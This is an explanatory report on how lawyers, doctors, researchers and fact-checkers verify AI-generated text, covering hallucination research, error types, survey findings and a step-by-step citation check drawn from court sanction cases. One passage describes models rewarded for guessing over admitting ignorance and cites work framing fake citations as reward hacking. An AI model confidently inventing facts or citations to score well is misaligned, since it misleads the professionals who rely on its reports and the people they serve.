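# How professionals check generative AI output, and how oversight should differ by field

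## What is checked in AI-generated text, and who answers for it

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code on request. The text usually comes from a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue or answer what a user types. Doctors use these models to draft letters, lawyers to draft briefs, and programmers to write code. Journalists and researchers use them to summarise and look things up. The output nearly always reads well but is sometimes wrong, so somebody has to check it before anyone acts on it.

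Verification means comparing an AI output with something outside it, such as a source, a record or a test, to find out whether it is right. Oversight covers who does the checking, when, with what tools and authority, and what record they keep. A hospital can employ careful verifiers and still have poor oversight if, for example, the doctor who knows the patient never sees the AI draft, or sees forty drafts at the end of a shift.

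### Why fluent text can be wrong

In the main phase of its training, a language model picks up the statistical patterns of written language. Models rarely misspell because spelling follows such patterns, but a stranger's date of birth can't be worked out from them. If the date appeared only once in the training text, or never, the model can still write an ordinary sentence that gives a plausible date. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. They also asked three popular models for the title of his dissertation, and each gave a wrong title and a wrong year. Researchers usually call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

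The explanation that Kalai and colleagues offer is mathematical. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them plausible errors picked at random. Now use the model to sort the pile, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The share of errors in the text that the model generates is then at least about twice the share of statements that it missorts. In full:

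error rate ≥ 2 × (missorting rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible erroneous ones, and δ, which is usually small after this phase, measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. A birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so the ratio lowers the bound very little, and a model that cannot tell the right date from the others will often write a wrong one. This holds even if every sentence in the training text is true. As a rough forecast, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has just finished this phase should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

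Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce these errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to how models are scored. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing scores an average of 0.1 points and declining scores zero, so developers who tune for these scores end up with models that guess. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), summarizing earlier work, notes that human raters add to the problem because they prefer answers that agree with them.

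Two separate faults are involved: the model lacks a fact, and it is rewarded for answering anyway. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both but do not separate them by experiment.

Newer models make fewer factual errors but still have much room for improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor on conversations that users had flagged for errors. These conversations are a hard sample, so the result does not indicate everyday error rates. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests factual recall with 6,000 questions in fields that include health, law and software engineering. As of September 2026, the most accurate model answered 67% correctly, and the rest were a mix of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

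### What looking things up changes

When a model lacks a fact, the system can look it up. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a collection of documents with the user's question, then gives the model the question and the passages it finds. The model writes its answer from both. Retrieval also gives the model information about events after its training.

Web search helps reduce hallucination a good deal. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on 950 deliberately hard opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each followed by further questions. Claude Opus 4.5, then the strongest model, had a hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and about 30% with it. Neither figure describes ordinary use, because the questions lean on obscure material and stronger models have come out since. The halving is probably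 more useful than either figure.

The errors that remain after retrieval have several causes. The search may return a passage that is on the right subject but lacks the needed fact, two documents may contradict each other, and models tend to miss material in the middle of a long text. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that search repeatedly, lists all three and adds that a false claim from one round can be carried into the next. Retrieval also does not remove the reward for answering, so the model may write an answer even when the documents contain none.

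*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight legal retrieval systems on 317 questions about the European data protection regulation and a national civil code. The study split each answer into single factual claims and counted those that were unsupported or contradicted. On the data protection questions, the best system got 1.5% of its claims wrong, but its answers averaged about 18 claims each, and 20% of the answers contained at least one bad claim. The worst system had a bad claim in nearly half its answers. These systems ran on models that are now old, but a low error rate per claim still adds up over a long answer, and a lawyer signs the whole answer.

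### Five kinds of error, five questions

It is easier to check a text for one kind of error at a time, because each kind needs a different comparison. The question "Is this right?" is too broad to be a useful starting point.

| Kind of error | Example | Question that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A brief cites a case that no court ever decided. | Does it exist? |
| Misstatement of a real source | An article credits a real study with a finding that the study never made. | Does the source support the statement? |
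| Omission | A summary of a hospital stay leaves out a drug allergy. | Is anything missing? |
| Outdated content | A memo gives a tax threshold that parliament changed last year. | Is it current? |
| Unsound judgement | A report blames a new policy for a fall in sales that began before the policy did. | Does the conclusion follow? |

How often a model fabricates depends heavily on what it is writing about. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five recent models on software packages, the ready-made components that programmers install, and found that 3.63% to 5.02% of package mentions were invented. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports fabrication rates of 11.4% to 56.8% for academic references across ten models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate among the models tested on packages but the highest among those tested on references. The two tests used different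 methods, but a model's low fabrication rate in one area seems to be a poor guide to its rate in another.

A misstated source is harder to catch than an invented one, because it turns up when the checker searches for it. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model cited a real paper, with correct reference details, for a set of test questions on time-sensitive knowledge, but the questions in that paper must have answers that do not change over time. An invented quotation from a real judgment also belongs in this category, since the checker can find the error only by opening the judgment. One document can contain both kinds of error. Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten fabricated authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresented authorities for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous.

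An omission leaves nothing in the text to look up, so the checker has to start with the record or the literature and ask what the draft should have included. This matters most when the draft summarizes other material. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) cites a blinded comparison of 100 hospital discharge summaries in which raters judged the AI-written ones equal to the physicians' in overall quality. But the AI versions contained more errors, mostly omissions, and raters thought them more likely to cause harm.

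Published hallucination figures often leave out outdated content and unsound judgement. Fan and colleagues, for example, exclude stale information and faulty reasoning from their definition of hallucination, arguing that these reflect different weaknesses. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a buyer who takes a low hallucination rate to mean a low error rate will be misled.

Unsound judgement can also start with the user. Das and colleagues found high hallucination rates on hand-written questions that contained a false assumption the model should have rejected. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues, without measuring a rate, that this is likely to affect people without a lawyer most, because they describe their problem through popular misconceptions about the law and the model may build its whole answer on one.

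### A brief and a letter

The first of two invented documents is a brief that an AI tool has drafted for a lawyer. The lawyer represents a tenant whose landlord returned her deposit late. The draft argues that a landlord who returns a deposit late must pay double, and cites *Harwell v. Tidemark Properties*, *Osei v. Brandt* and the state's deposit statute.

The lawyer first checks whether both cases exist by searching a case-law database. She finds *Osei* but not *Harwell*, under that citation or any other. She then opens *Osei* to check whether it supports the draft's statement, and reads that the court ordered double payment because the landlord had lied about damage, and that lateness alone would not have been enough. To see whether anything is missing, she looks at the later decisions that the database lists as citing *Osei*. In one, which the draft omits, the same court ruled against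 a tenant on nearly identical facts. She also checks whether the law is current and finds that the legislature has since cut the draft's 30-day deadline for landlords to 21 days. Finally, she checks whether the conclusion follows. With the rest corrected, double payment depends on whether this landlord lied, and the draft offers no evidence that he did. The database supplies the rule for this last check, but the lawyer has to work out whether it supports the conclusion.

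An AI tool used the ward notes to draft the discharge letter for an 81-year-old woman who had spent five days in hospital with pneumonia. The letter is for her family doctor, and the doctor who treated her in hospital asks the same questions about it. It describes a second chest X-ray, but the record shows only one. It gives her kidney function as normal, but the laboratory result was abnormal. It also lists a blood-pressure tablet as a current medicine, although the ward stopped it on day three, and advises her to keep taking it, which makes no sense because her blood pressure was low all week.

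The letter also omits two recent falls at home, which the patient's daughter mentioned on the last morning but nobody entered in the record. A colleague could compare the letter with the record line by line and not notice the omission, because the falls are missing from both. Only the doctor who was at the bedside can add them, if she still remembers them.

Anyone with access to a public database can repeat the lawyer's search, including the judge and the opposing side, which has a strong incentive to do so. The brief also contains private information, such as the date the tenant moved out, which is in the client's file. Nobody can check the clinician's letter against a public database. Stoiacovici and colleagues call clinical drafts directly auditable because a checker can compare the draft with the source record. This is true of details in the record, but anything else has to be checked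 against the clinician's memory, and the family doctor who receives the letter may have access to neither.

### Relying on a draft and signing it

Checkers themselves are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Fluent writing probably makes this worse. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) cites earlier research in which users took fluent, confident presentation as a sign of credibility whether or not the content was accurate. People can also make the opposite mistake and give up on a useful system after seeing it make one error.

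The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Karnatak and colleagues object that this definition depends only on whether the user's decision matched the facts, not on how the user reached it. By this definition, a doctor who signs ten correct letters without reading them has relied on the AI appropriately each time. The objection is fair, and it means that a run of good outcomes is weak evidence that anyone is checking the output.

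Clinicians report checking most AI output, but not all of it. Stoiacovici and colleagues surveyed staff at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, and the 56 who regularly used AI for documentation said they verified an average of 70% of outputs line by line. Of these users, 64% had encountered at least one error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted the tools more tended to verify less (a correlation of −0.31). These are self-reports from one hospital, and the correlation does not establish that trust causes people to check less.

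Sign-off means that a named person takes responsibility for an output, for example by signing a letter or filing a brief. In the professions covered here, the person who uses the output normally remains responsible for it, whatever tool produced the draft. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose clerk told him that a first draft contained fabricated quotations. He asked the AI tool Claude to correct them, filed the result without reviewing it, and paid a $1,000 fine for the false quotations that remained.

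UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a court rule requiring verification that the authorities in filings "exist and are accurately cited". The rule covers fabrication and at least some misstatement. The tenant's brief could satisfy it and still omit the adverse decision, and her lawyer would have to answer for that too.

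## Do professionals in different fields expect the same checks?

Lawyers, doctors, academic researchers and fact-checkers tend to want to see where an AI statement came from and to think a person should answer for it. They agree less about confidentiality and which tasks a machine may do, and what they actually check varies a lot even within one profession. Most of the evidence comes from small interview studies and self-reported surveys that each cover a single field, so any comparison between fields is rough.

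### Similar tools, different choices

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, compared four fields directly. They interviewed 16 people in the United States: six in medicine, four in journalism, four in the public sector (public health and welfare) and two in law. Five of the 16, including one of the two in law, were mainly researchers who had worked closely with practitioners. The interviews ran from October 2023 to October 2024 and covered chatbots as well as older predictive tools, such as scores that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

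The study asked why people do or don't use AI tools in the first place, which is a different question from how they check the output. The answers still matter here, because some of them came down to whether people thought they could catch the tool's mistakes. Yu and colleagues group the reasons under four factors:

- The person's background. Experienced professionals often trust their own judgement over a tool's, particularly when they know things about a patient or client that the tool doesn't.
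- Their view of the model. Participants worried about hallucinations and about output that came without an explanation. One said that doctors struggle to judge which models are any good.
- The consequences for them, which include lawsuits, damage to their reputation and extra work.
- The effects on others, such as an employer who wants faster work or a patient whom an error could harm.

The first of the study's two case studies is about document search, which Yu and colleagues call e-discovery. The term comes from litigation, but they use it for any gathering and sorting of digital material. Nine participants from journalism, law and the public sector described using AI for this. The medical participants said doctors rarely did, although doctors spend a lot of time going through patient histories.

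Journalists often work on unfamiliar subjects, so a search tool is more useful to them. A public health participant liked asking AI for spreadsheet formulas because a wrong one is easy to spot when you type it in and it doesn't work. Doctors already had validated tools, such as established risk scores, and doubted that the new models added anything. They also worried about being sued. One participant in the medical group said that a doctor who pays for expensive malpractice insurance doesn't want instructions from an algorithm "unless they're going to take the liability away".

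High stakes can't be the whole explanation, because lawyers also face serious liability and still use these tools. Their clients pay by the hour, so a faster search saves the clients money, and some firms want their lawyers to take on more clients. But the legal practitioner also described a drawback. An associate who had read every document knew the whole case, and would sometimes pull out one that the software had failed to mark as relevant. Such omissions are hard to find without reading at least some of the documents it left out.

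The medical half of this comparison may already be out of date. In early 2026, about 70% of the regular AI users in a Romanian survey by Stoiacovici and colleagues were using AI for discharge summaries, which condense the record of a hospital stay.

The second case study is about rewriting a message for a particular audience, for example by translating it, removing jargon or changing the tone. Participants in journalism, medicine and the public sector described this use. Medical participants were positive about putting clinical text into language patients could follow, because patients can't share in a decision they don't understand. Neither participant in law mentioned it. Yu and colleagues suggest that lawyers value their own words more, and quote a description of lawyers as "the world's most highly paid rhetoricians".

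A public health participant described a problem with a model's vaccine analogies. When asked for one for Latino and Hispanic communities, the model suggested a soccer game. For Black and African American communities, it suggested a bulletproof vest. The model had improved when the participant later repeated the test. A database search would not have caught the original problem, so the check depended on somebody who knew the audience.

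Two people not mentioning a use is weak evidence about a whole profession. Yu and colleagues add that the use was also missing from a 2024 survey by the Thomson Reuters Institute. Thomson Reuters sells legal research services and AI tools to law firms and accountants, so it has a commercial interest in how professionals see AI. Yu and colleagues also cite a 2023 report by Clio for the finding that lawyers are interested in AI but wary of hallucinations. The finding may well be right, but it is also convenient for Clio, which sells software made for lawyers.

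Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found contrary evidence in a larger interview study, *Reimagining Legal Fact Verification with GenAI*. Some of the 18 lawyers they interviewed used AI to translate documents and polish English emails. These lawyers work on business deals and compliance, mostly with Chinese company records, and the study is more recent. Either the type of work or the later date could explain why the two groups of lawyers differ, but the difference no longer looks like one between law and other fields.

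### A source that the checker can open

Han and colleagues interviewed 18 lawyers who check facts for a living. Before a company sells shares or buys a competitor, these lawyers find out whether what it says about itself is true, for example who really owns it. They call this fact verification, and it covers contracts, public registers and the client's own account as well as AI output. The researchers recruited the lawyers through one author's social media and then through referrals. Thirteen of them had two years' experience or less, so the study mostly describes people who do the groundwork, and the partners who sign might answer differently.

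Seven of the 18 stressed that they need to see where AI output comes from. One wanted every detail about a shareholder to come with a link and a dated screenshot from the official register. Another wanted footnotes that open the full text of the law. A third suggested a reliability label, such as 99% for information from an official website.

The label is a worse idea than the link because a percentage might help a lawyer decide what to check first, but it doesn't give her a source to compare the output with. Official sites can also be wrong or out of date. Another lawyer in the study complained that some public platforms update slowly, so a missing entry can mean that there is nothing to report or that nobody has published it yet. Thirteen lawyers said that companies may curate even their public disclosures to look good, and twelve considered site visits critical. Even with a perfect link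 to the register, the lawyer still has to find out whether the information there is true.

Fact-checkers also have trouble tracing sources. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026), in *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI*, interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers from 28 organisations working in 41 countries, who reported this problem along with hallucinations, uneven performance across languages, and uncertainty because the models' output is probabilistic. *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking* (2024), based on interviews with 38 people at 29 organisations, had already listed a lack of transparency among fact-checkers' concerns. A similar complaint remains even though much better models have come out since.

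Academic researchers and lawyers both want a traceable source, but they judge it by different standards. Researchers want the original publication, and they care whether it is academic and reputable. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 researchers use AI for their own work. Participants frequently rejected blogs, Wikipedia and other sources they didn't consider academic. One rejected a paper because its journal didn't seem highly ranked, and another looked up an author's record in a publications directory. A lawyer would ask whether a provision is still in force and whether the text is official. A tool that only adds links to everything would not serve either group very well.

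Doctors in the study by Yu and colleagues put more weight on evidence that a tool was safe and on being able to question it. One explained that doctors are used to discussing hard cases with colleagues, whereas many AI tools give only a single recommendation. Participants spoke more favorably of chatbots because they allow a back-and-forth. A conversation with the model may help a doctor see what to look up, but it doesn't verify the answer, and a model can produce fluent arguments for a wrong answer.

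### Responsibility, secrecy and what stays with people

Everyone in these studies who discussed responsibility seems to have put most of it on people. Fifteen of the 18 lawyers in the study by Han and colleagues said that their accountability makes AI errors much more serious, because an invented regulation becomes the lawyer's own problem once it is in a draft. Some AI vendors offer to compensate law firms for losses that a chatbot causes, but a participant told Yu and colleagues that the lawyer still answers to the client. The fact-checkers describe AI as an assistant in work that people lead. The expectation is less settled in medicine, where one participant said the software company, the programmer, the health system or the doctor might be liable, and didn't know which it would be.

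This agreement probably shows less than it seems to. Professionals are unlikely to tell an interviewer that nobody needs to answer for their work, and even someone who signs without reading could sincerely say that somebody should.

Professionals differ more over confidentiality. Fourteen of the 18 lawyers raised it, since the documents they most need to check are often the most secret. Some firms use software to remove names and identity numbers, but one lawyer said it misses things and someone has to check the result by hand. Lawyers don't use AI if a client forbids it, however secure the tool is. Confidentiality also limits how AI can help with checking, because a lawyer who can't upload a contract can't ask the tool to compare a summary with it.

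In the Romanian hospital, confidentiality was one of the main issues on which staff who used AI differed from staff who didn't. Stoiacovici and colleagues found that 66% of non-users were concerned about it, against 30% of regular users, who usually used ChatGPT. The regular users may have good reasons to worry less about patient data, or they may not know what happens to the text they enter. Only about one in five people in either group knew of any guidance from the hospital.

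Concern about factual errors was about as common among regular AI users (73%) as among the rest (77%), so it can't explain who uses AI. It may not explain who checks the output either.

The table shows what people in each field said they expect. The rows come from different studies with different questions, so a gap may only mean that the researchers didn't ask about that item.

| Field | Evidence | Traceable sources | Human responsibility | Confidentiality | Tasks kept for people |
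|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Han and colleagues; Yu and colleagues | A link or dated screenshot for each fact | The lawyer answers for everything in the document | Redact first; the client can forbid AI | Judging whether evidence is credible and sufficient; final verification |
| Medicine | Yu and colleagues; Stoiacovici and colleagues | More emphasis on proof that the tool is safe | Doctors expect to carry the liability but are unsure how it will fall | A concern for 30% of regular users and 66% of non-users | Decisions that doctor and patient make together |
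| Academic research | Visani Scozzi and colleagues | The original publication, from a reputable outlet | The researcher answers for what goes into a paper | Outside the study's questions | No agreed list; researchers judge a source's authority themselves |
| Fact-checking | Bozkurt and colleagues | Wanted, but hard to get from current tools | People lead the work and AI assists | Not among the main concerns | Work at the core of fact-checking principles |
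| Public sector | Yu and colleagues | Output that staff can test for themselves | AI advice is one input among several | Not a main theme | Deciding whether a public message is fit to send |

The table has no row for accountants or consultants because none of these studies interviewed them as practitioners. Their position is probably closest to the lawyers', since they also sign documents about other people's confidential business, but that is a guess.

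The last column is also less firm than it looks. Fact-checkers told Bozkurt and colleagues that they draw clear boundaries around automation, yet some of their organisations run public chatbots that check claims for readers. A person probably doesn't read every answer before it goes out. Organisations can all truthfully say that they protect the core of their work and still draw the boundary in different places.

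### What people do when they use AI

Visani Scozzi and colleagues have the best evidence on behaviour, because they watched people work. Their 16 participants were doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in fields from law to psychology. Each spent 30 minutes on a research task they had already planned to do with AI, thinking aloud while the researchers recorded the screen, and then answered questions. The researchers did not tell them beforehand that the study was about verification, so they were less likely to check just to impress the researchers.

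Nine of the 16 said outright that they didn't trust these models but used them anyway. Six put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or something similar. This can be sensible, because most of what a researcher reads never ends up in a paper. But by then the researcher may have forgotten which claims were unchecked, or a false claim may have already shaped the project. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that researchers may never do the later check.

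People also chose not to fix some errors. One participant noticed that the AI had named the wrong version of a model in a paper she was summarising, but carried on because it "amounts to the same thing" for her purpose. She then checked a point about where the paper's data came from, because she was mainly interested in the data. This is a fairly good use of limited time if the person can tell which details matter.

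Familiarity with the subject affected how participants checked, though not always in the same way. Those who summarised a familiar paper checked the points that clashed with their memory, while those who summarised an unfamiliar one often accepted the result. Another participant came across a method she had never heard of, decided that it was "I guess, useful" and moved on. People who don't know a subject have the most need to check, but often the least reason to suspect an error. A few other participants did say that unfamiliar topics call for more checking.

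One successful check could also lead a professional to stop checking. A participant who had previously received inaccurate quotations looked up one of several quotations in an AI summary. The participant found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph, judged it correct, and did not check the others. A quotation that joins two sentences without marking the break is arguably inaccurate. Even a perfect quotation would have been little evidence that the others were accurate.

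Some people checked and still got it wrong. One researcher using Consensus, a search tool for academic papers, trusted a mistaken "systematic review" label and discarded the paper because the task didn't call for reviews. Others searched a source for the AI's exact words and found nothing because the AI had rephrased the passage. Another participant asked the model three times for sources and got fabricated references in academic format and the same two links repeatedly. A survey asking whether people verify AI output would count most of these cases as verification.

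### Two surveys of medical staff

The Romanian survey of 126 staff asked how much AI output they check, and regular AI users reported checking 70% of outputs line by line. It also found that 64% of users had caught a clinically relevant error at least once. That figure doesn't measure how many letters contain errors, and it excludes errors that users missed.

Individuals vary widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 17.5 percentage points. The unchecked 30% may reflect selective checking rather than carelessness. For example, a doctor might read a discharge summary line by line but only skim a translation of a routine leaflet. Stoiacovici and colleagues point out that they can't distinguish selective checking from complacency.

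The link between more trust and less checking is uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.53 to −0.06, so the true relationship could be fairly strong or close to zero. Users who had come across a clinically relevant error reported checking 74% of outputs, against 64% for those who had not. Coming across an error may lead people to check more, but people who check more also find more errors, and a survey at a single point in time can't show which came first.

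Checking appears to be much less common in Pakistan. In *The Verification Gap*, Sajjad, Mirza and colleagues (2026) surveyed 373 medical students, trainees, physicians and faculty recruited through WhatsApp and other social media. The questions about checking concerned academic and research work, so the results don't show how respondents check patient notes. Of the respondents, 59% said they usually did not verify AI output before using it. Another 32% said they checked selected outputs or references, 7% trusted most output that looked scientifically convincing, and only five people (1.3%) checked nearly everything.

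Fifty-nine percent of respondents chose the answer that they used AI mainly to save time, energy and effort and usually did not verify the output. Because this was a single answer, someone who uses AI to save time but checks a few things might have chosen it for its first half. But the analysis also puts the 7% who trust convincing output in the comparison group. With them added to the 59%, about two-thirds of respondents say they do little or no checking.

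Sajjad and colleagues also described two situations and asked people what they would do. In the first, 37% assumed that convincing references in AI text were real. In the second, where one reference turned out to be fabricated, 54% would delete it and keep using the rest, while 27% would check everything else first. The second situation is probably more informative, because one invented reference is a good reason to doubt the others from the same draft.

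Nearly 94% of respondents said they had come across AI information that proved incorrect or fabricated when checked, but 40% said they had never heard that AI can make up scientific information. At least a third of the sample must therefore have given both answers, which are hard to reconcile. These respondents may have thought of the mistakes they found as ordinary errors, or they may have hurried through the form. Either way, it would be unwise to rely on the exact percentages.

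Formal research training made no clear difference to whether people verified AI output, but people with training were much more likely to always disclose their use of AI (52%, compared with 17% of those without). This may be because many journals require disclosure and the rule is quick to teach, while checking takes time on every draft. The survey didn't test this explanation.

### Does the field make the difference?

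Professionals in different fields seem to share expectations about human responsibility, and those in law, research and fact-checking also seem to share expectations about traceable sources. This is less clear for medicine. Professionals don't share expectations about confidentiality, which even colleagues in one hospital disagreed about.

The second half is harder to support, because the differences within a field are at least as striking as those these studies show between fields. Both surveys covered medical staff, but they found very different levels of checking. Some of that gap must come from the questions, because one asked what share of clinical documents people check and the other asked which habit best describes them in academic work. But within the Pakistani survey, where everybody answered the same question, 74% of medical students usually did not verify, against 46% of residents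 (doctors in specialist training). Even one person's checking can vary by task, as with one of the academics, who said that she checked strictly when she was writing and more loosely on side tasks.

Lawyers reported the strictest checks in these studies, but no one observed them at work. Those who spoke to Han and colleagues described reviewing every clause manually and said that tracing an AI's citations could take longer than doing the work by hand. The researchers acknowledge that such accounts may differ from what people do when they are busy. The court decisions on fabricated citations in the previous section show that at least some lawyers file work they haven't checked. Half-hour screen recordings of 16 lawyers might show them checking much as the academics did.

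The participants weren't typical either. Yu and colleagues required experience with AI and interviewed 16 of the 58 people they contacted. The Romanian researchers invited 315 staff, and 46% returned a questionnaire. People with strong views for or against AI may have been more willing to take part, and because the studies recruited differently, their samples may be biased in different directions.

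None of these studies used identical questions with matched groups. Yu and colleagues came closest, using a common interview approach in all four fields, but their questions were open-ended and the groups differed in size and in the mix of practitioners and researchers. Han and colleagues call for comparisons across professions. A useful comparison would give the same questions to lawyers, doctors and researchers with similar experience, then have each group check a draft from its own field containing a known number of planted errors. This would show whether the groups expect the same checks and how many errors each group finds.

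## Checking citations and quotations

A citation is easier to verify than most of what an AI tool writes because the checker knows which source to compare it with. Checking a legal citation takes five steps. Doing them in order saves time because a checker who finds that a case doesn't exist can skip checking the quotation.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Find the authority in an independent database | Invented cases; citations that lead to a different case | Real cases that the draft misdescribes |
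| Read it | Cases about another subject or with another result | Small changes in quoted wording; later reversals |
| Compare every quotation | Invented, altered or misattributed words | Accurate quotations used misleadingly; false paraphrases |
| Confirm that it supports the proposition | Real cases that do not back the claim | Decisions on the other side that the draft omits |
| Check that it is still good law in the right jurisdiction | Overruled decisions, repealed statutes, rulings from courts that don't bind this one | Contrary decisions that never mention the cited case |

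### How to carry out each step

An independent database is one whose contents the AI tool did not write, such as a court's own website or the subscription services Westlaw and Lexis. The lawyer looks up the reporter citation, which gives the volume and page where a decision appears, and confirms that the name, court and year match the draft. In a New York trademark case, a brief cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C., LLC* at "908 F.3d 49". Judge Katherine Polk Failla noted in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* that this page belongs to a criminal appeal.

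The lawyer, Steven Feldman, defended the citation with a screenshot of a Google Scholar search that showed a real case with a similar name but a different citation. That case was about credit reporting and did not mention the New York statute he was discussing. A search for an invented case can also return a real document, because judges often name invented cases when they sanction lawyers for citing them. UNC Law Library discusses how legal databases represent these invented cases. A lawyer who gets a hit still has to find the decision itself.

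Whoever checks a citation should also get the source's text from the database. When the court in *Mata v. Avianca* questioned the cases the lawyers had cited, they submitted what looked like copies of the opinions. Charlotin records that ChatGPT had generated these copies as well.

Reading later decisions that cite a case is useful but doesn't replace reading the case itself. Feldman described checking some citations this way, and Failla objected that this shows only what another court thought the case said. Carla Wale, who directs a university law library, likewise says in KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) that lawyers have to read whatever cases the tool suggests.

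The quickest way to check a quotation is to search the opinion for a short, distinctive phrase and then compare the whole passage word by word. A general web search is not enough. In one filing, Feldman attributed a sentence to *Mata* that does not appear in that decision. Failla found the sentence in a law firm's article about the case, so anyone who had searched the web for it would have found it too and might have stopped there.

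The fourth step takes the most legal judgement. Good lawyers can disagree about its result, though they should rarely disagree about whether a case exists. It helps to write down the draft's claim in one sentence and mark the passage in the opinion that supports it. The passage must be part of the court's ruling, not a dissent or a summary of what one party argued, and the facts must be close enough for the ruling to apply.

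The errors at these steps often turn up together. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that one party's briefs cited cases that did not exist, quoted words that were not in the cited cases, and cited cases that did not support the point being made. Including misstatements of fact, the court counted over two dozen problems. A lawyer who only searched for the case names would have missed many of them.

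For the last step, lawyers use a citator, a service that lists later decisions citing a case and flags any that overruled or criticized it. A flag may concern a different point from the one in the brief, so the lawyer has to read the later decision. A case with no flag may still be outdated, because a new statute can change the rule without any court overruling the case. Jurisdiction also matters, because a court follows some courts' decisions and not others'. Failla remarked that any reasonable lawyer should have hesitated over a federal case from the District of Columbia cited in an argument about New York state law.

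If the lawyer cannot complete a step of the check, they should remove the citation. Feldman said he had lost access to a research service and could not verify some of his cases, and Failla answered that he should not have cited them. Lawyers should fully check every citation, not just a sample, because a single invented case can lead to a sanction.

### References in medicine and research

The same procedure works for medical and academic references, but the databases are different. The checker searches for the paper in PubMed, an index of biomedical research, or looks up its DOI, the permanent identifier that most journals give each article. The title, authors, journal and year should all belong to the same paper. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) describes a reference that would have failed this check. A lawyer for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had used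 Claude to produce a citation for a real academic source, but the citation had a false title and false authors.

The next step is to read the paper itself, because an abstract can leave out the limits of a result. Medical drafts quote papers less often than legal briefs quote judges, so the third step is mostly checking numbers, such as a dose, the number of patients or the size of an effect. Searching for the draft's exact words often fails when the tool has paraphrased, as some of the researchers in the previous section found.

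A draft can cite a real paper, report its numbers correctly and still be wrong about the patient. To decide whether the paper supports a medical claim, the checker looks at who took part in the study and what was measured. A trial in healthy adults under 65 is weak evidence for a dose meant for a frail 81-year-old woman. A drug that lowered blood pressure in a trial does not necessarily prevent strokes.

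Medicine has no exact equivalent of a citator. PubMed marks retracted papers, but it may not mark a study that three later trials contradict, so the checker should also look for a recent systematic review or guideline. Just as a lawyer checks jurisdiction, the checker should confirm that the guideline applies in this country and to this kind of patient. Medicine usually has no opposing side with a reason to check the references, and references may make advice more persuasive to a physician who never opens them.

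### Three AI reviews and no reader

Feldman represented Affable Avenue, one of the defendants in *Flycatcher*. In June 2025 he asked the court to dismiss the claims against his client. Two days later, Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed him a list of at least 13 cited cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the words he had quoted. Feldman later told the court that 14 of the 60 cases he had cited did not exist.

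Under oath, he said that he had found cases through Google and vLex, a research service with some AI features. He then ran some of his arguments through vLex, put the brief through a cite-checking program called Paxton AI, and ran it through AI once more. He suggested that this review had introduced the false citations and that he had mistaken them for corrections. He admitted that he had not fully cite-checked the brief himself. He could have used Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association library but said he did not have the time.

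Failla did not believe that the review had caused the errors. She found that AI had invented the cases and that Feldman had never properly verified them. The three rounds of review are therefore Feldman's own account. If they did happen, and the invented cases were there from the start, the reviews must have caught very little or repeatedly missed the same errors. Had each round caught even half of the invented cases that reached it, there would have been about 112 at the start for 14 to remain, in a brief that eventually cited 60.

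Feldman's next two filings were a response to the court's demand for an explanation, which contained the false *Mata* quotation, and a proposed reply brief, which contained the *Himmelstein* citation. On February 5, 2026, Failla struck out Affable's papers and entered default judgment against it, so the client lost without a decision on the merits. She called this an extraordinary step and based it on the whole pattern, including Feldman's evasive answers and his refusal to check his citations after repeated warnings. The 14 invented cases alone would probably not have led to a default judgment.

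In October she awarded MacMull $38,877.59 in fees and costs. According to National Law Review (2026), he had asked for $43,086.59, and she cut the fees by 10%, largely because Feldman practised alone and had limited means. The article also calls MacMull the plaintiff's lawyer, a small mistake that a reader relying on it would repeat. Failla's February opinion shows that he represented another defendant.

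### Why an AI tool cannot vouch for its own citations

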